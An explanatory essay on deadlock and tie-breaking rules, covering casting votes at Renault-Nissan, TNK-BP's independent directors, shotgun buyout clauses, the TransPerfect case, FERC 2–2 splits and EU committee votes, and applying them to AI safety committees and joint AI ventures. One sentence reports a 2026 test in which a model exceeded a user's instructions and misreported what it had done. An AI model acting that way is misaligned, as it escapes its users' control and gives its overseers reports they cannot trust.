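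The carmakers Renault and Nissan each owned half of Renault-Nissan B.V. (RNBV), the Dutch company that managed their alliance. Its management board had ten members, five from each partner. According to Groupe Renault's *2020 Universal Registration Document*, the chair and vice-chair had four votes each and the other members had one, so each partner had eight votes. Renault's chief executive was the chair and Nissan's was the vice-chair. The chair also had a casting vote, so Renault won if its members all voted one way and Nissan's all voted the other.

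The four-vote seats made attendance important because majorities were counted among the members present or represented. If the chair had missed a meeting without appointing a proxy, Renault would have had four votes to Nissan's eight, with no tie to break. Even the absence of one ordinary Renault member could have turned an 8–8 tie into an 8–7 defeat.

Renault controlled who held the casting vote because it chose its own chief executive. After Carlos Ghosn resigned in January 2019, Thierry Bolloré became Renault's chief executive and, under the agreements with Nissan, chair of RNBV (Groupe Renault, 2019).

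The casting vote covered a defined set of decisions, which Groupe Renault lists as three-, five- and ten-year plans, product plans, the sharing of vehicle platforms and engines, and principles of financial policy. On larger matters, such as strategic investments above $500 million, RNBV could only make proposals, which either company could refuse. Day-to-day operations also stayed with the two companies, so Nissan could run its factories without winning votes at RNBV.

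On March 12, 2019, Renault, Nissan and Mitsubishi Motors created an Alliance Operating Board. Renault had two of the four seats, including the chair's, and Nissan and Mitsubishi had one each. If the board had decided by majority and given the chair a casting vote, Renault could have won every 2–2 split. The companies instead required consensus, so any of the three could block a decision. BusinessLIVE's *Nissan and Renault break up chairmanship after Ghosn’s ouster* (2019) described the change as a move to put the partners on a more equal footing.

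RNBV and its casting vote still existed on paper. Groupe Renault said that the new board had taken over RNBV's governance functions "in practice", but that RNBV continued to exist and supported the new board. Renault Group (2023) reported that in November 2023 a new agreement replaced both the 2019 memorandum and the older master agreement behind RNBV's board. Renault and Nissan then each held 15% of the other's shares. Before that, Renault had owned 43% of Nissan with voting rights, while Nissan's 15% of Renault carried none. BloombergQuint's *Renault and Partner Nissan Reach Accord Over Board Dispute* called this arrangement a long-running source of friction.

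Renault says that RNBV always decided by consensus. If so, the casting vote may have done little harm, or Nissan's members may have agreed to things because they knew they would lose a vote. The outcomes would look the same either way. But the partners did care about the difference, since they dropped the casting vote even though Renault said it had never needed it.

### The independent directors at TNK-BP

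TNK-BP was a Russian oil company that BP owned equally with AAR, a group of Russian billionaires' companies. In 2008 AAR nominated five of TNK-BP's ten directors, according to Petroleum News' *Our Arctic Neighbors*, so the board could split evenly between the two owners. After a bitter dispute that year, the owners agreed in a memorandum of September 4 to cut their directors to four each and add three independent ones (BP, 2008).

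BP (2009) announced the final agreement on January 9, 2009. Both owners had to agree on the independent directors, and they chose the former German chancellor Gerhard Schröder, the British businessman James Leng and Alexander Shokhin, who led a Russian business association. BP said a week later that the purpose was to avoid deadlock on the new board of 11. Each owner had four directors and a majority required six votes, so an owner needed two of the three independents to outvote the other.

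The agreement required unanimous board support for substantial acquisitions and contracts, projects outside the business plan and several other matters, so independent directors could not break a deadlock on any of these. In March 2011 the board considered whether TNK-BP should take BP's place in a share swap and Arctic exploration deal with the state oil company Rosneft. Amos reported in *TNK-BP Board Offers No Solution in Standoff* (2011) that BP's four directors rejected the plan. TNK-BP's chief executive said that all the other directors had supported it, which would make the vote 7–4, but the plan needed all 11. AAR's four directors and two of the independents opposed a rival proposal from BP, which also failed.

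Schröder and Leng resigned in December 2011. According to The Moscow Times' *Schröder, Leng Said to Depart From TNK-BP* (2011), relations between the owners were strained, and the board had just heard about possible claims for damages over the failed Rosneft deal. There was no official reason for the resignations.

The board could not continue with nine directors, because its quorum was eight directors from the owners and all three independents. The Moscow Times' *TNK-BP Board Meeting Off* (2012) reported that it cancelled a meeting planned for February 24, 2012. BP then nominated Evert Henkes, a former Shell manager, who became the second independent, but the board was still one director short. Neftegaz.RU's *TNK-BP May 25 Board meeting cancelled, 2012 Q1 dividend decision postponed indefinitely* (2012) records that the company also cancelled its May meeting and could not declare its first-quarter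 dividend.

The board talked by teleconference in July for the first time since December 9. According to Neftegaz.RU's *BP Directors Propose $1 billion TNK-BP Dividend* (2012), the ten directors could approve an additional dividend by unanimous vote, but they could not declare the regular one, appoint senior managers or approve strategic deals above $100 million. The search for the last independent director had not started.

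On November 8, 2012, after Rosneft had agreed to buy out both owners, AAR (2012) announced changes to the company's articles that let the ten directors act. By then the board had lacked a quorum for about 11 months. The change also made ties possible again, because four directors from each owner and two independents could split 5–5.

The owners had created the independent seats to prevent deadlock, but the board could not reach a quorum unless those seats were filled. Either owner could prolong the standstill by refusing to agree on a candidate. They could have avoided this by basing the quorum on the number of directors in office, or by agreeing on substitutes while they were still on good terms. A safety committee that relies on an outside expert to break ties can take either precaution when it appoints its first expert.

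### Who should break a tie about an AI model

An AI company could give the casting vote to an executive, to a chair who sits only on a controlling nonprofit's board, to an outside expert or to a government nominee.

| Holder | Who appoints and removes the holder | Access to evidence | What may influence the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who chairs the committee | The company's board | Direct access to staff and test results | Responsibility for revenue and launch dates |
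| Chair who sits only on the nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | Mostly what the company provides | Colleagues who also sit on the company's board |
| Outside expert | Usually both sides by agreement | Whatever the contract guarantees | Hope of reappointment or other paid work |
| Government nominee | A minister or agency | Company reports, and possibly secret information about threats | National security, politics or a rivalry with another country |

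An executive knows the most about the model but often proposed the launch. Suppose an executive chair always votes to ship and the other three members are each right 80% of the time. If a tie blocks the release, a launch needs two of those three members' votes, and the committee releases 10.4% of unsafe models. With a casting vote, the chair needs only one of them, and the committee releases 48.8%. At the same 5% risk as before, the expected loss rises from 0.36D to 1.23D. A charter could reduce this risk by treating a chair whose pay depends on the launch as having a conflict of interest, which under the British model would remove the casting vote.

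A chair who sits only on the nonprofit's board, like the chair of OpenAI's committee, has no board role in planning the company's sales. That independence is weaker if the nonprofit's board can replace the chair the week before a difficult vote, especially when most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. A fixed term and a rule that the board may remove the chair only for stated reasons would help. The chair also needs the right to question the people who ran the tests, because managers who control the evidence can influence the casting vote without having a vote themselves.

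An outside expert is the only one of the four candidates for the casting vote who can readily supply the separate evidence that makes a fifth opinion valuable. The expert needs time with the model before the committee meets to gather that evidence. If the company calls the expert only after a 2–2 split, the committee must either accept a hurried opinion or wait again. The fee should be the same whichever way the expert votes, and the company should not be able to offer the expert other work during the term.

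A government nominee does not depend on the company's revenue and may know about attacks or foreign programs unknown to the company. But the nominee's superiors may want the model for their own agencies or want it delayed until after an election, and the nominee may be unable to explain a vote based on secret information. A government that wants to stop dangerous releases would do better to take that power by law, so that a court can review its reasons. The nominee would help the committee more by providing evidence than by casting the deciding vote.

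The charter should also specify what happens when the holder of the casting vote is absent. Letting the vote pass to whoever chairs the meeting, as in Britain, gives members a reason to schedule meetings around who will be in the chair. Under the German rule, nobody inherits the vote. That works well under an approval rule, where a tie blocks the release, but under a halt rule a tie would let the model ship just because the chair was absent. A committee that relies on a casting vote to halt releases should therefore name a deputy in advance and let the chair vote remotely.

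### Whether a casting vote discourages compromise

Members who know they will win a tie have less reason to offer concessions. After the Thyssenkrupp vote, an employee representative quoted in Eurometal's *Thyssenkrupp approves sale of tk Steel stake* said the chair's double vote had "buried the last hopes for a fair and democratic co-existence". Winning this way may have made later negotiations harder for the company, which still needed its steelworkers to cooperate.

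Russwurm defended the power as a way to get decisions made. In *Thyssenkrupp can’t afford delays over future of steel unit, chairman says*, he argued that the business had already waited too long and that a chair had a duty to make sure the board reached appropriate decisions. He did not rule out using the double vote again. TNK-BP's missed dividends support his point. A board that cannot decide harms a company that must pay its owners, hire managers or keep a factory running.

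The objection about compromise also applies to every other tie rule, because any default favors somebody. If ties block a release, members who oppose it can refuse to bargain as comfortably as German shareholders can. A casting vote changes which side has to make the offers. Suppose two members want to ship a model now and two want eight more weeks of tests. If ties block the release, the first pair has a reason to propose four weeks, but it has no reason to propose any delay if one of its members is the chair and has a second vote.

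Both pairs have a reason to settle if a neutral person will break the tie and neither pair can predict how. Each could lose completely, so both may prefer a four-week delay to that risk. That incentive disappears once the tie-breaker becomes known for siding with one pair. Germany's second ballot gives members another chance to talk, but it doesn't change who wins if they fail to agree.

The argument from paralysis is weak for a new release under an approval rule, because the company can bring the model back with better evidence. The argument is much stronger once a model is in use and may be causing harm, because then the failure to decide leaves people exposed. A charter can treat the two cases differently:

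> The chair has no casting vote on a motion to approve a release. If votes are equal on a motion to halt a release or withdraw a model, the chair has a casting vote. If the chair is absent or has a conflict of interest, the deputy named in this charter holds the casting vote.

Under this clause, members who want to launch a model need a majority. If the model later causes harm, a chair with one ally on a committee of four can withdraw it.

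## Writing a deadlock clause for two equal partners

Two companies that each own half of a venture usually appoint equal numbers of directors, so any serious disagreement can end in a tie. They could give one side a casting vote, as Renault and Nissan did, or add independent directors, as TNK-BP's owners did. Partners who want neither can rely on a deadlock clause.

A typical clause defines a deadlock and requires a cooling-off period, a meeting of the two chief executives and mediation. An expert or an arbitrator may then decide the dispute. If it is still unresolved, one partner buys the other out, or they wind up the venture by selling its assets, paying its debts and dividing what is left.

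Without a clause, a tie usually leaves things as they are. Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotguns and Deadlocks*, quote an old treatise on partnership law: if the partners are equally divided, "those who forbid a change must have their way." They report that American courts apply this rule even when the change would help the business or when the partner who blocks it gains personally.

### Defining the deadlock

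The partners may disagree about what counts as a change. In the 1950s, Stroud and Freeman ran a grocery store in North Carolina as equal partners. Stroud told a supplier, National Biscuit, that he would not be liable for any more bread, but Freeman ordered more. The court made the partnership pay for it because Stroud, as one of two partners, lacked the majority needed to end Freeman's authority to buy bread. Stopping the purchases counted as the change, so Freeman, who wanted to keep buying, won the tie.

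A joint AI venture that updates its model every month could have the same argument. The partner who objects to the next update needs a majority to stop it if it counts as ordinary business, while the partner who wants to release it needs the majority if it counts as a new decision. The partners can avoid the argument by making each release a reserved matter in the contract, which means it requires both partners' consent.

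The definition of a deadlock could read:

> A deadlock exists if the board has voted twice on the same reserved matter, at least seven days apart, without reaching a majority. It also exists if one partner's directors have missed two meetings called to vote on the matter. Either partner may then give written notice of the deadlock.

Requiring two votes makes it harder for a departing partner to turn a single bad meeting into a buyout. The sentence about missed meetings prevents a partner from avoiding a deadlock by never turning up to vote.

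The contract also has to specify how the venture operates during the dispute. If it keeps to the last approved budget, the partner who wants to spend less has no reason to settle quickly, and a venture that needs more computing power each quarter soon runs short of it. A rule that keeps new models unreleased and existing ones on sale helps a partner who opposes a launch but hurts one who wants to withdraw a model.

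### The steps before a buyout

A cooling-off period only prolongs the interim arrangement unless the partners use it to do something, such as run another test. Referring the dispute to the chief executives can help because they can trade concessions across the whole relationship, for example by accepting a later launch in return for a larger share of next year's budget. Referral adds little if the directors were already voting on the chief executives' instructions.

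A mediator helps the partners negotiate but cannot impose a result, whereas an expert or arbitrator can. An expert usually answers a technical question, such as what an asset is worth or whether a product meets a specification. An arbitrator hears both sides and rules on their legal rights. Neither is well suited to choosing a business strategy for two owners who want different things.

The clause should name the expert or arbitrator and a substitute. Landeo and Spier describe an agreement between two business partners that sent ties to a particular rabbi, or to a person named by a local rabbinical council if he or a second rabbi was unavailable. When a dispute arose, one partner argued that the council did not exist.

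Each step needs a deadline. With 14 days for cooling off, 14 for the chief executives, 30 for mediation and 30 for an expert, the process takes 88 days before either partner can start a buyout. That is reasonable for a dispute over a factory but long for one over a model that competitors may overtake in the meantime.

### Naming a price for half the company

A buyout needs a price, and the owners of a private company often know its value better than any outside appraiser. A shotgun clause, also called a Texas shootout, uses that knowledge. One owner names a price for a half share, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. This is like dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose.

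In Landeo and Spier's main example, a company is worth $400 million while its two owners are deadlocked and would be worth $500 million if either owned it alone. If the first owner names a price of $225 million, the second buys and is left with $275 million. If the first names $275 million, the second sells, and the first is left with $225 million. The first owner does best by naming $250 million, which gives each of them half.

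Without the clause, an owner would sell for anything above $200 million, half the deadlocked value, and would pay up to $300 million to buy the other out. The two could bargain for a long time over a price in between. With the clause, neither would accept less than the $250 million they could get by naming a price.

Sealed bids give the same result in this simple case. Each owner submits a bid for the other's half, and the higher bidder buys at the price it bid. Neither would bid more than $250 million, because selling its half for $250 million is better than paying $251 million for the other half of a $500 million company.

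Both methods become less fair when the owners differ. The table applies Landeo and Spier's numbers to two owners, A and B.

| Situation | Method | Price of a half share | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the company is worth $500m | Either owner names a price, or sealed bids | $250m | $250m | $250m |
| B cannot raise cash | A names a price | $10m | $490m | $10m |
| Only A knows it is worth $500m | B names a price | $125m | $375m | $125m |
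| Only A knows it is worth $500m | A names a price | $250m | $250m | $250m |
| Worth $500m under A but $400m under B | A names a price | $201m | $299m | $201m |
| Worth $500m under A but $400m under B | B names a price | $249m | $251m | $249m |
| Worth $500m under A but $400m under B | Sealed bids | $201m | $299m | $201m |

The $10 million offer works because B cannot raise the money to buy, even though buying would bring a huge profit. Contracts commonly allow 30 to 60 days to arrange finance, and some let the buyer pay in installments. B can also move first. If B names $249 million, A does better by buying than by selling, so B gets almost half without borrowing.

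In the rows about private information, B believes there is a 75% chance that the company is worth $250 million and a 25% chance that it is worth $500 million. If B names $250 million for a half share and the company is worth only that much, A sells and B pays the full value of the company for half of it. B therefore names $125 million, and loses out if the company is worth $500 million.

A sealed bid puts B in a similar position. B is reluctant to bid much above $125 million because a bid of $130 million might win the low-value company, leaving B with $120 million. A can predict this, so A can also bid well below $250 million for the high-value company.

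If A names the price instead, and B is equally likely to buy or sell, A cannot gain by misstating it. Suppose the company is worth *V* and A names *p*. A receives *p* if B buys and is left with *V* − *p* if B sells, so A expects *V*/2 whatever the price.

### Testing who should name the price

Landeo and Spier tested this with 62 students at the University of Alberta, who played 16 rounds in changing pairs. The company was worth 250 tokens in about three quarters of rounds and 500 in the rest, and only one player in each pair knew its value. In some sessions the informed player had to name the price, and in others the uninformed player did.

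| Who named the price | Value of the company | Informed player's average | Uninformed player's average | Rounds with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed player | 250 | 113 | 137 | 60% |
| Informed player | 500 | 242 | 258 | 40% |
| Uninformed player | 250 | 137 | 113 | 82% |
| Uninformed player | 500 | 361 | 139 | 7% |

Letting the informed player name the price almost doubled what the uninformed player received from a valuable company and prevented the largest losses. It did not make exactly equal splits more common across both company values. They occurred in about 55% of rounds, compared with 63% when the uninformed player named the price, because informed players sometimes asked too much for a low-value company.

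The uninformed players bought 90% of the time at a price of 125 and sold 97% of the time at 250, whereas the theory assumes they choose between buying and selling at random. This gave informed players an even stronger reason to be honest. A player with a company worth 500 tokens could expect 250 tokens from naming 250 but only about 150 from naming 125, because the other player would usually buy at the low price.

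According to the table of buyouts, the owner with better information should name the price, but if one owner could run the company better, the other should name it. These rules conflict when one owner has both advantages, as the developer probably does in a venture between an AI developer and an investor. Disclosure can narrow the gap in knowledge but not the gap in ability, so a contract can require the developer to open its accounts and test results and then let the investor name the price. The contract can also give the seller an extra payment if the buyer soon resells the company for more.

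The owners' roles may change after they sign the contract, so they may prefer to wait until a dispute arises and then let somebody choose who names the price. Canadian courts sometimes do this. In *Kinzie v. Dells*, a British Columbia court said that the party best able to judge the company's value would normally name the price. It gave the buyer 90 days to find the money, after which the assets would go on the open market.

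A named price is useful only if the owner who named it has to honor it. In a Wisconsin case, Frederick Decker offered his brother David almost three times what David's stake was worth. David agreed to sell, and Frederick refused to pay. The trial court eventually ordered Frederick to sell his own stake to David at market value. A contract can discourage such refusals by letting the other owner buy the defaulting owner's stake at a discount, which some contracts set at 10%.

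### Why owners rarely use a shotgun clause

Partners include shotgun clauses in contracts much more often than they use them. In a survey reported in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009), all 33 respondents from a real estate trade association had included one in their agreements, but 82% said they rarely or never used it. The survey could not show whether deadlocks were rare or owners had found other ways to separate.

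Brooks and colleagues explain why an owner might prefer to make an ordinary offer instead of naming a shotgun price. In the $500 million example, naming a shotgun price gets the first owner $250 million. If that owner instead offers $201 million for the other half, the other owner might accept, because half of the deadlocked company is worth only $200 million. The first owner would then have $299 million. But if the other owner refuses, both remain in the deadlock the clause was supposed to prevent.

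In their model, an owner who does not know the company's value never voluntarily names a shotgun price, and an informed owner names one only when the value is in a middle range. Suppose a jointly owned company could be worth anything up to $400 million, and ending joint ownership always adds $100 million. An informed half-owner would name a shotgun price only if the company's value under joint ownership was between about $139 million and $261 million. The owner would offer to sell if the value was below that range and to buy if it was above.

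In a test of the prediction, 116 students could choose between an ordinary offer and a shotgun price. When both players knew the value, more than 90% of offers were ordinary ones, and 15% of pairs failed to separate. When an uninformed player made the offer for a high-value company, 51% of pairs failed to separate. Informed players named a shotgun price in about a third of rounds, more often than the theory predicted for this experiment.

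The brewer Carlsberg, for example, owned a Russian beer business, Baltic Beverages, jointly with Scottish & Newcastle, and their agreement contained a shotgun clause. Instead of using the clause, Carlsberg joined Heineken in a bid for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle. The chairman of Baltic Beverages accused Carlsberg of trying to get the business cheaply, and Scottish & Newcastle began an arbitration claim before accepting the takeover in April 2008.

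A drafter who wants the clause to end deadlocks should therefore make its use compulsory after a certain date and say who must name the price. *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) reports that contracts typically leave that role open, which leads to unequal and inefficient results. An optional clause may still have some value as a deterrent. *The Texas Shoot Out under Knightian Uncertainty* (Bauch and Riedel, 2022) argues that just having the clause can stop owners from breaking up too early, because they cannot put reliable probabilities on what would happen if they used it.

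### When a court has to separate the owners

The dispute over TransPerfect, a translation company with more than 3,500 full-time employees, shows how long a separation can take in court. Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded the company in 1992 while they were a couple, and Elting ended their engagement in 1997. Elting held 50 of the 100 shares, Shawe held 49, and his mother, Shirley Shawe, held one, which let the company describe itself as majority women-owned. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Shawe v. Elting* (2017), Shawe treated his mother's share as his own, so he and Elting in effect each controlled half the shares. The bylaws provided for three directors, but Elting and Shawe were the only ones.

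They fought over hiring, bonuses, office leases and payments to themselves, and each held up decisions the other wanted. The company remained profitable, but staff were leaving and it had made no acquisitions since 2013. Acquisitions had generally supplied 16.5% to 20% of its annual revenue. In May 2014 Elting asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian, a person who takes charge of a company under the court's supervision, and to have the company sold.

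Section 226 of Delaware's corporation law allows the court to appoint a custodian if the stockholders are too divided to elect directors. The court can also appoint one if a split among the directors threatens the business with irreparable injury and the stockholders cannot end the split. Elting and Shawe agreed that they could not elect directors, so the court could appoint a custodian under the first condition without proof of harm to the business.

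After a six-day trial, the court appointed a custodian to mediate and gave the owners several months to settle. When mediation failed, the court considered leaving them alone, giving the custodian a permanent tie-breaking role, or ordering a sale. It rejected the permanent tie-breaker because the owners were fairly young, and an outsider might have had to settle their arguments for decades. In August 2015 it ordered a sale and made the custodian a third director until the sale was complete.

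The judge asked the custodian to consider a shotgun sale between the two founders, Shawe and Elting. The custodian instead recommended an auction in which outsiders could also bid, as the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018) recounts. The custodian's advisers approached about 97 firms. Shawe, who had opposed the sale, made the winning offer, which would give Elting about $287 million after tax. After the custodian had signed with Shawe, a competitor's owner offered her about $7.5 million more. Elting, who had requested the sale, objected to its outcome, but the court approved the sale.

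The main legal objection was that section 226 does not let a court force stockholders to sell shares in a solvent company. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that Shawe had raised it too late. The court added that the objection would have failed anyway, because the statute requires a custodian to continue the business "except when the Court shall otherwise order."

Justice Karen Valihura dissented, arguing that shares are personal property and that Delaware's other laws expressly state when somebody may take them from an unwilling owner. She also pointed out that nobody had found an earlier section 226 case in which a court ordered such a sale over a stockholder's objection. Shirley Shawe argued that the sale might be an unconstitutional taking of her share, but the majority declined to consider this because she had not raised it at trial.

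Valihura's objection about notice is a good reason to write a clause, since owners who have agreed to a buyout know they may lose their shares. In *Elting v. Shawe*, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the sale, which TransPerfect valued at $770 million, on May 3, 2018, almost four years after Elting's petition.

A deadlock clause does not always keep the owners out of court. In *Haley v. Talcott*, two men owned a restaurant's premises through a 50/50 company and had both guaranteed its $720,000 loan. Their agreement included an exit clause, but it would not have released Haley from the guarantee, so the court dissolved the company. An exit clause for an AI venture would similarly have to cover more than shares. It should specify who keeps the model weights, who may continue using them and who pays for unexpired computing contracts.

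### Which steps suit a dispute about a release

A buyout decides who owns the venture, and the new owner then decides whether to release the model. It also favors the partner who expects to make more money from the venture. Suppose, as in the table for owners of unequal ability, that the venture is worth $500 million to a partner who would ship its new model and $400 million to one who would hold it back. The partner who wants to ship can name $201 million for the other half and take over. Sealed bids give the same result.

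The cautious partner might pay some amount, *h* million dollars, to prevent a dangerous release. It then prefers to buy if 400 + *h* − *p* is greater than *p*, so the other partner has to name a price of at least (400 + *h*)/2 to be sure of taking over. Naming that price is worthwhile only up to $250 million. The cautious partner therefore ends up with the venture only if *h* is more than 100 and it can raise the cash. Harm to the public affects the outcome only to the extent that the cautious partner would pay to prevent it.

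Winding up the venture is not a safe way to break a deadlock if both partners keep a copy of the model, because either could then release it alone. An arbitrator can decide whether the contract required a particular test, but a ruling that a partner complied with the contract is not evidence that the model is safe.

An expert decision is more useful when the partners disagree about a fact that tests can establish. In September 2026 OpenAI canceled a planned release after tests found that the model could exceed a user's instructions and misreport what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). An outside evaluator could measure how often a model does this, but whether one failure in a thousand tasks is acceptable depends on how the partners weigh harm against delay. They should therefore agree on the limit before they see the result.

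In the earlier example, a tied release has a 5% risk of being unsafe, holding back a safe model does a harm of D, and releasing an unsafe one does 50 times as much. Blocking every tied release does an average harm of 0.95D. Following an independent expert who is right 90% of the time would reduce that to about 0.35D, plus the harm from waiting for an answer. As with a casting vote, the expert has to bring separate evidence.

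Mediation and talks between chief executives are better for disagreements about launch conditions. For example, one partner may accept a launch to 500 approved customers but reject a launch to everybody. However, both chief executives may want the revenue and overrule directors who understood the tests. The clause can let them agree on a narrower or later release but bar them from waiving a safety limit.

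A venture could put these choices into its contract as follows:

> If the directors tie on a release, the model stays unreleased. Either partner may ask the named evaluator to decide a question of fact about the model, and the answer binds both partners. Neither partner may start a buyout because of a tied vote on a release. A change of ownership does not count as approval of a release.

The last two sentences stop a partner from using a safety dispute to force a sale, but a buyout for another reason could still remove the only owner who objected. If the partners want the veto to survive such a buyout, they have to give it to someone who owns no shares, such as an independent safety director.

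### Releases that never reached the joint board

These steps all assume that the partners bring the release to a joint body. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a body, the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed OpenAI's models. The 2026 testimony about the board in *Musk v. Altman* concerned models that bypassed review, rather than tied votes. One was a version of GPT-4 that people used in India before the board had reviewed it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, also described a model that supposedly needed no review.

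Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, alleged that Sam Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, to assume this was true. Schizer answered that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer was an opinion about governance, not evidence that the events had happened. Altman rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

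Neither news report says who sat on the Deployment Safety Board, how it voted or whether it still exists, so we can't tell from them what would have happened if the two companies had tied. Neither an approval rule nor a halt rule would have made a difference for a model that was never put before the board.

A joint board can make bypass harder by controlling access as well as votes. The partners could set up their systems so that engineers cannot open a new model to customers until one authorized person at each company has approved it. The contract should also cover claims that a model is exempt:

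> A partner that believes a model needs no review shall say so in writing and give its reasons. The model stays unreleased until the other partner agrees in writing or the named evaluator decides that the exemption applies. If a partner releases a model without the required review, it shall withdraw the model until the joint board approves it.

Under this clause, an executive who says the lawyers have exempted a model has to produce a document the other company can check. If the other partner doesn't respond, the model stays unreleased, so the evaluator needs a short deadline for deciding whether a minor update is exempt.

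## Deciding what applies during a split and after a deadline

A deadline can turn an approval rule into a halt rule. Suppose a company may release a model only with its committee's approval, but the charter gives the committee 14 days to decide and treats silence as consent, which lawyers call deemed consent. If the members are still split 2–2 after that, the company may release the model. Members who object therefore need a majority to refuse the release before the deadline, just as they would need one to stop it under a halt rule.

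Companies have a good reason to want a deadline, since a committee could otherwise block a launch by never putting it on the agenda. A charter can set a deadline without favoring release. For example, it can require a vote within 14 days and, if the committee misses that deadline, either treat the launch as refused or send the decision to the full board.

### How a 2–2 vote lets a utility change its prices

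The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity prices, works under a deadline that favors the applicant. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a utility that wants to change its prices or terms files the change with FERC and waits 60 days. The change then takes effect unless FERC orders otherwise. FERC has five seats and acts by a majority of the members present, so when only four commissioners are serving, a 2–2 split lets the change take effect.

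This happened twice within about two weeks in 2021. One case concerned PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for about fifty million people. PJM holds auctions in which power companies promise, three years ahead, to have generating capacity available. Its minimum offer price rule raises bids that might push the auction price down artificially. In December 2019 FERC voted 2–1 to make PJM apply the rule to power plants with state subsidies, and in July 2021 PJM filed a much narrower version. According to the Third Circuit's *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the commissioners split 2–2 and the narrower rule took effect in September, replacing the one a majority had ordered.

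The other case concerned the Southeast Energy Exchange Market, a platform on which utilities trade electricity every 15 minutes. Commissioners Christie and Danly voted to accept the proposal, while Glick and Clements voted to reject it, according to the federal appeals court's decision in *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2023). The proposal took effect on October 12. Christie and Danly had opposed PJM's rule, so each pair of commissioners won one case, and both times the winning pair was the one that agreed with the utilities.

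The statute also sets a deadline for FERC to act on objections. Anyone who wants to challenge a FERC order in court must first ask FERC for a rehearing, and can treat the request as denied if FERC does nothing for 30 days. FERC's silence therefore counts as accepting the utility's filing and as rejecting the objection to it. A drafter should check every deadline in a charter for this effect, because "deemed approved" in one clause and "deemed denied" in another can both help the same side.

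The deadline also shifts the burden of proof. A utility must justify a price increase while FERC reviews it under section 205, but once the price is in effect, a challenger must show that it is unlawful. If a safety committee lets a deadline pass, members who could have asked the company for evidence of safety might likewise have to find evidence of danger themselves.

FERC can extend the 60-day period by asking for missing information. It did so twice after the Southeast utilities filed their proposal in February 2021, hoping to start in May. Each answer restarted the clock, so the proposal took effect eight months after the first filing. A safety committee with a deadline needs a similar power, but a tied committee can't use it if every request requires a majority. The charter could let any two members restart the clock once by naming a test result that the company has not supplied.

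### Challenging a result that no majority chose

Before 2018, opponents of a filing could not go to court after a tie. In 2014 an auction run by ISO New England, the region's grid operator, raised capacity costs from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion in one year. Two commissioners wanted to examine whether sellers had used market power to raise prices. The other two would have approved the result, so the prices took effect. The advocacy group Public Citizen and the state of Connecticut sued, but the court dismissed the case because the deadlocked commission had taken no action for judges to review. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016), the D.C. Circuit conceded that this leaves it without jurisdiction "in what may be the hardest cases".

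Congress changed the law in 2018. Under the amended text, which FindLaw reproduces, if FERC fails to act because of a 2–2 split or the lack of a quorum, that counts as an order accepting the change, so opponents can ask for a rehearing and then appeal. Each commissioner must also put a written explanation on the record. The amendment didn't change the default, so a tie still lets the utility go ahead.

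Power producers tested the new law by challenging PJM's price rule. They argued that a deadlocked agency has no reasons of its own, so a court must always find its inaction arbitrary. The Third Circuit rejected this argument in December 2023 because, if it were accepted, any opponent could defeat a change that took effect after a tie by suing. The court applied the same lenient standard it would apply to a majority's order. It considered the statements of all four commissioners, found that the supporters had given adequate reasons in an 86-page joint statement, and left the rule in place.

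Those statements came too late to affect the vote. Danly (2021) explained his opposition in *Commissioner James Danly Statement* on October 27, four weeks after FERC announced that the rule was in effect. A safety committee's charter should require written reasons before the deadline, while they can still change a colleague's mind.

Appeals can also take a long time. On November 12, 2021, opponents of the Southeast exchange asked FERC for a rehearing, and FERC rejected the request as two days late. In July 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the request was on time. FERC's last day to act had fallen on Columbus Day and the opponents' last day to file on Veterans Day, so both deadlines moved to the next day. By the time of the ruling, the exchange had been operating for eight months. The court sent the case back to FERC, which unanimously reaffirmed the exchange's transmission rules, according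 to Utility Dive. A charter can prevent this kind of dispute by specifying the hour each period ends and whether weekends and holidays count.

If a company does want silence to permit a release, it can limit what silence approves. Under a federal law on tribal gambling, an agreement counts as approved if the Secretary of the Interior does not act within 45 days, but only to the extent that it complies with the law. The D.C. Circuit has held that the Secretary must therefore reject an agreement that does not comply. In the same way, a charter could let silence approve a routine update only if the model has passed tests that the committee chose in advance.

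### When EU governments reach no opinion

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), often has to put detailed measures to a committee of national representatives. Under the examination procedure in *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), the committee needs a qualified majority to support or oppose a measure, which according to DW means 15 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither side has enough votes, the committee gives "no opinion", and the result depends on the subject and the stage.

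| Result of the vote | First committee | Appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favor | Commission must adopt the measure | Commission must adopt the measure |
| Qualified majority against | Commission may not adopt it, but may amend it or appeal | Commission may not adopt it |
| No opinion, most subjects | Commission may adopt it | No appeal needed |
| No opinion on health, safety, taxation or financial services | Commission may not adopt it, but may amend it or appeal | Commission may adopt it |

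"No opinion" also blocks a measure in the first committee if a simple majority of countries opposes it, or if the law behind the measure requires it. The EU's law on novel foods includes this requirement in its article on *Committee procedure* (2015). In the appeal committee, "no opinion" blocks only certain long-term trade restrictions.

The renewal of the weedkiller glyphosate in 2023 went through both stages. The countries reached no opinion on a proposal to approve it for another ten years on October 13, nor did the appeal committee on November 16. The existing approval was due to expire on December 15, and *Commission Daily News* (2023) announced that the European Commission had to decide before then. The Commission chose to renew the approval, with conditions and restrictions.

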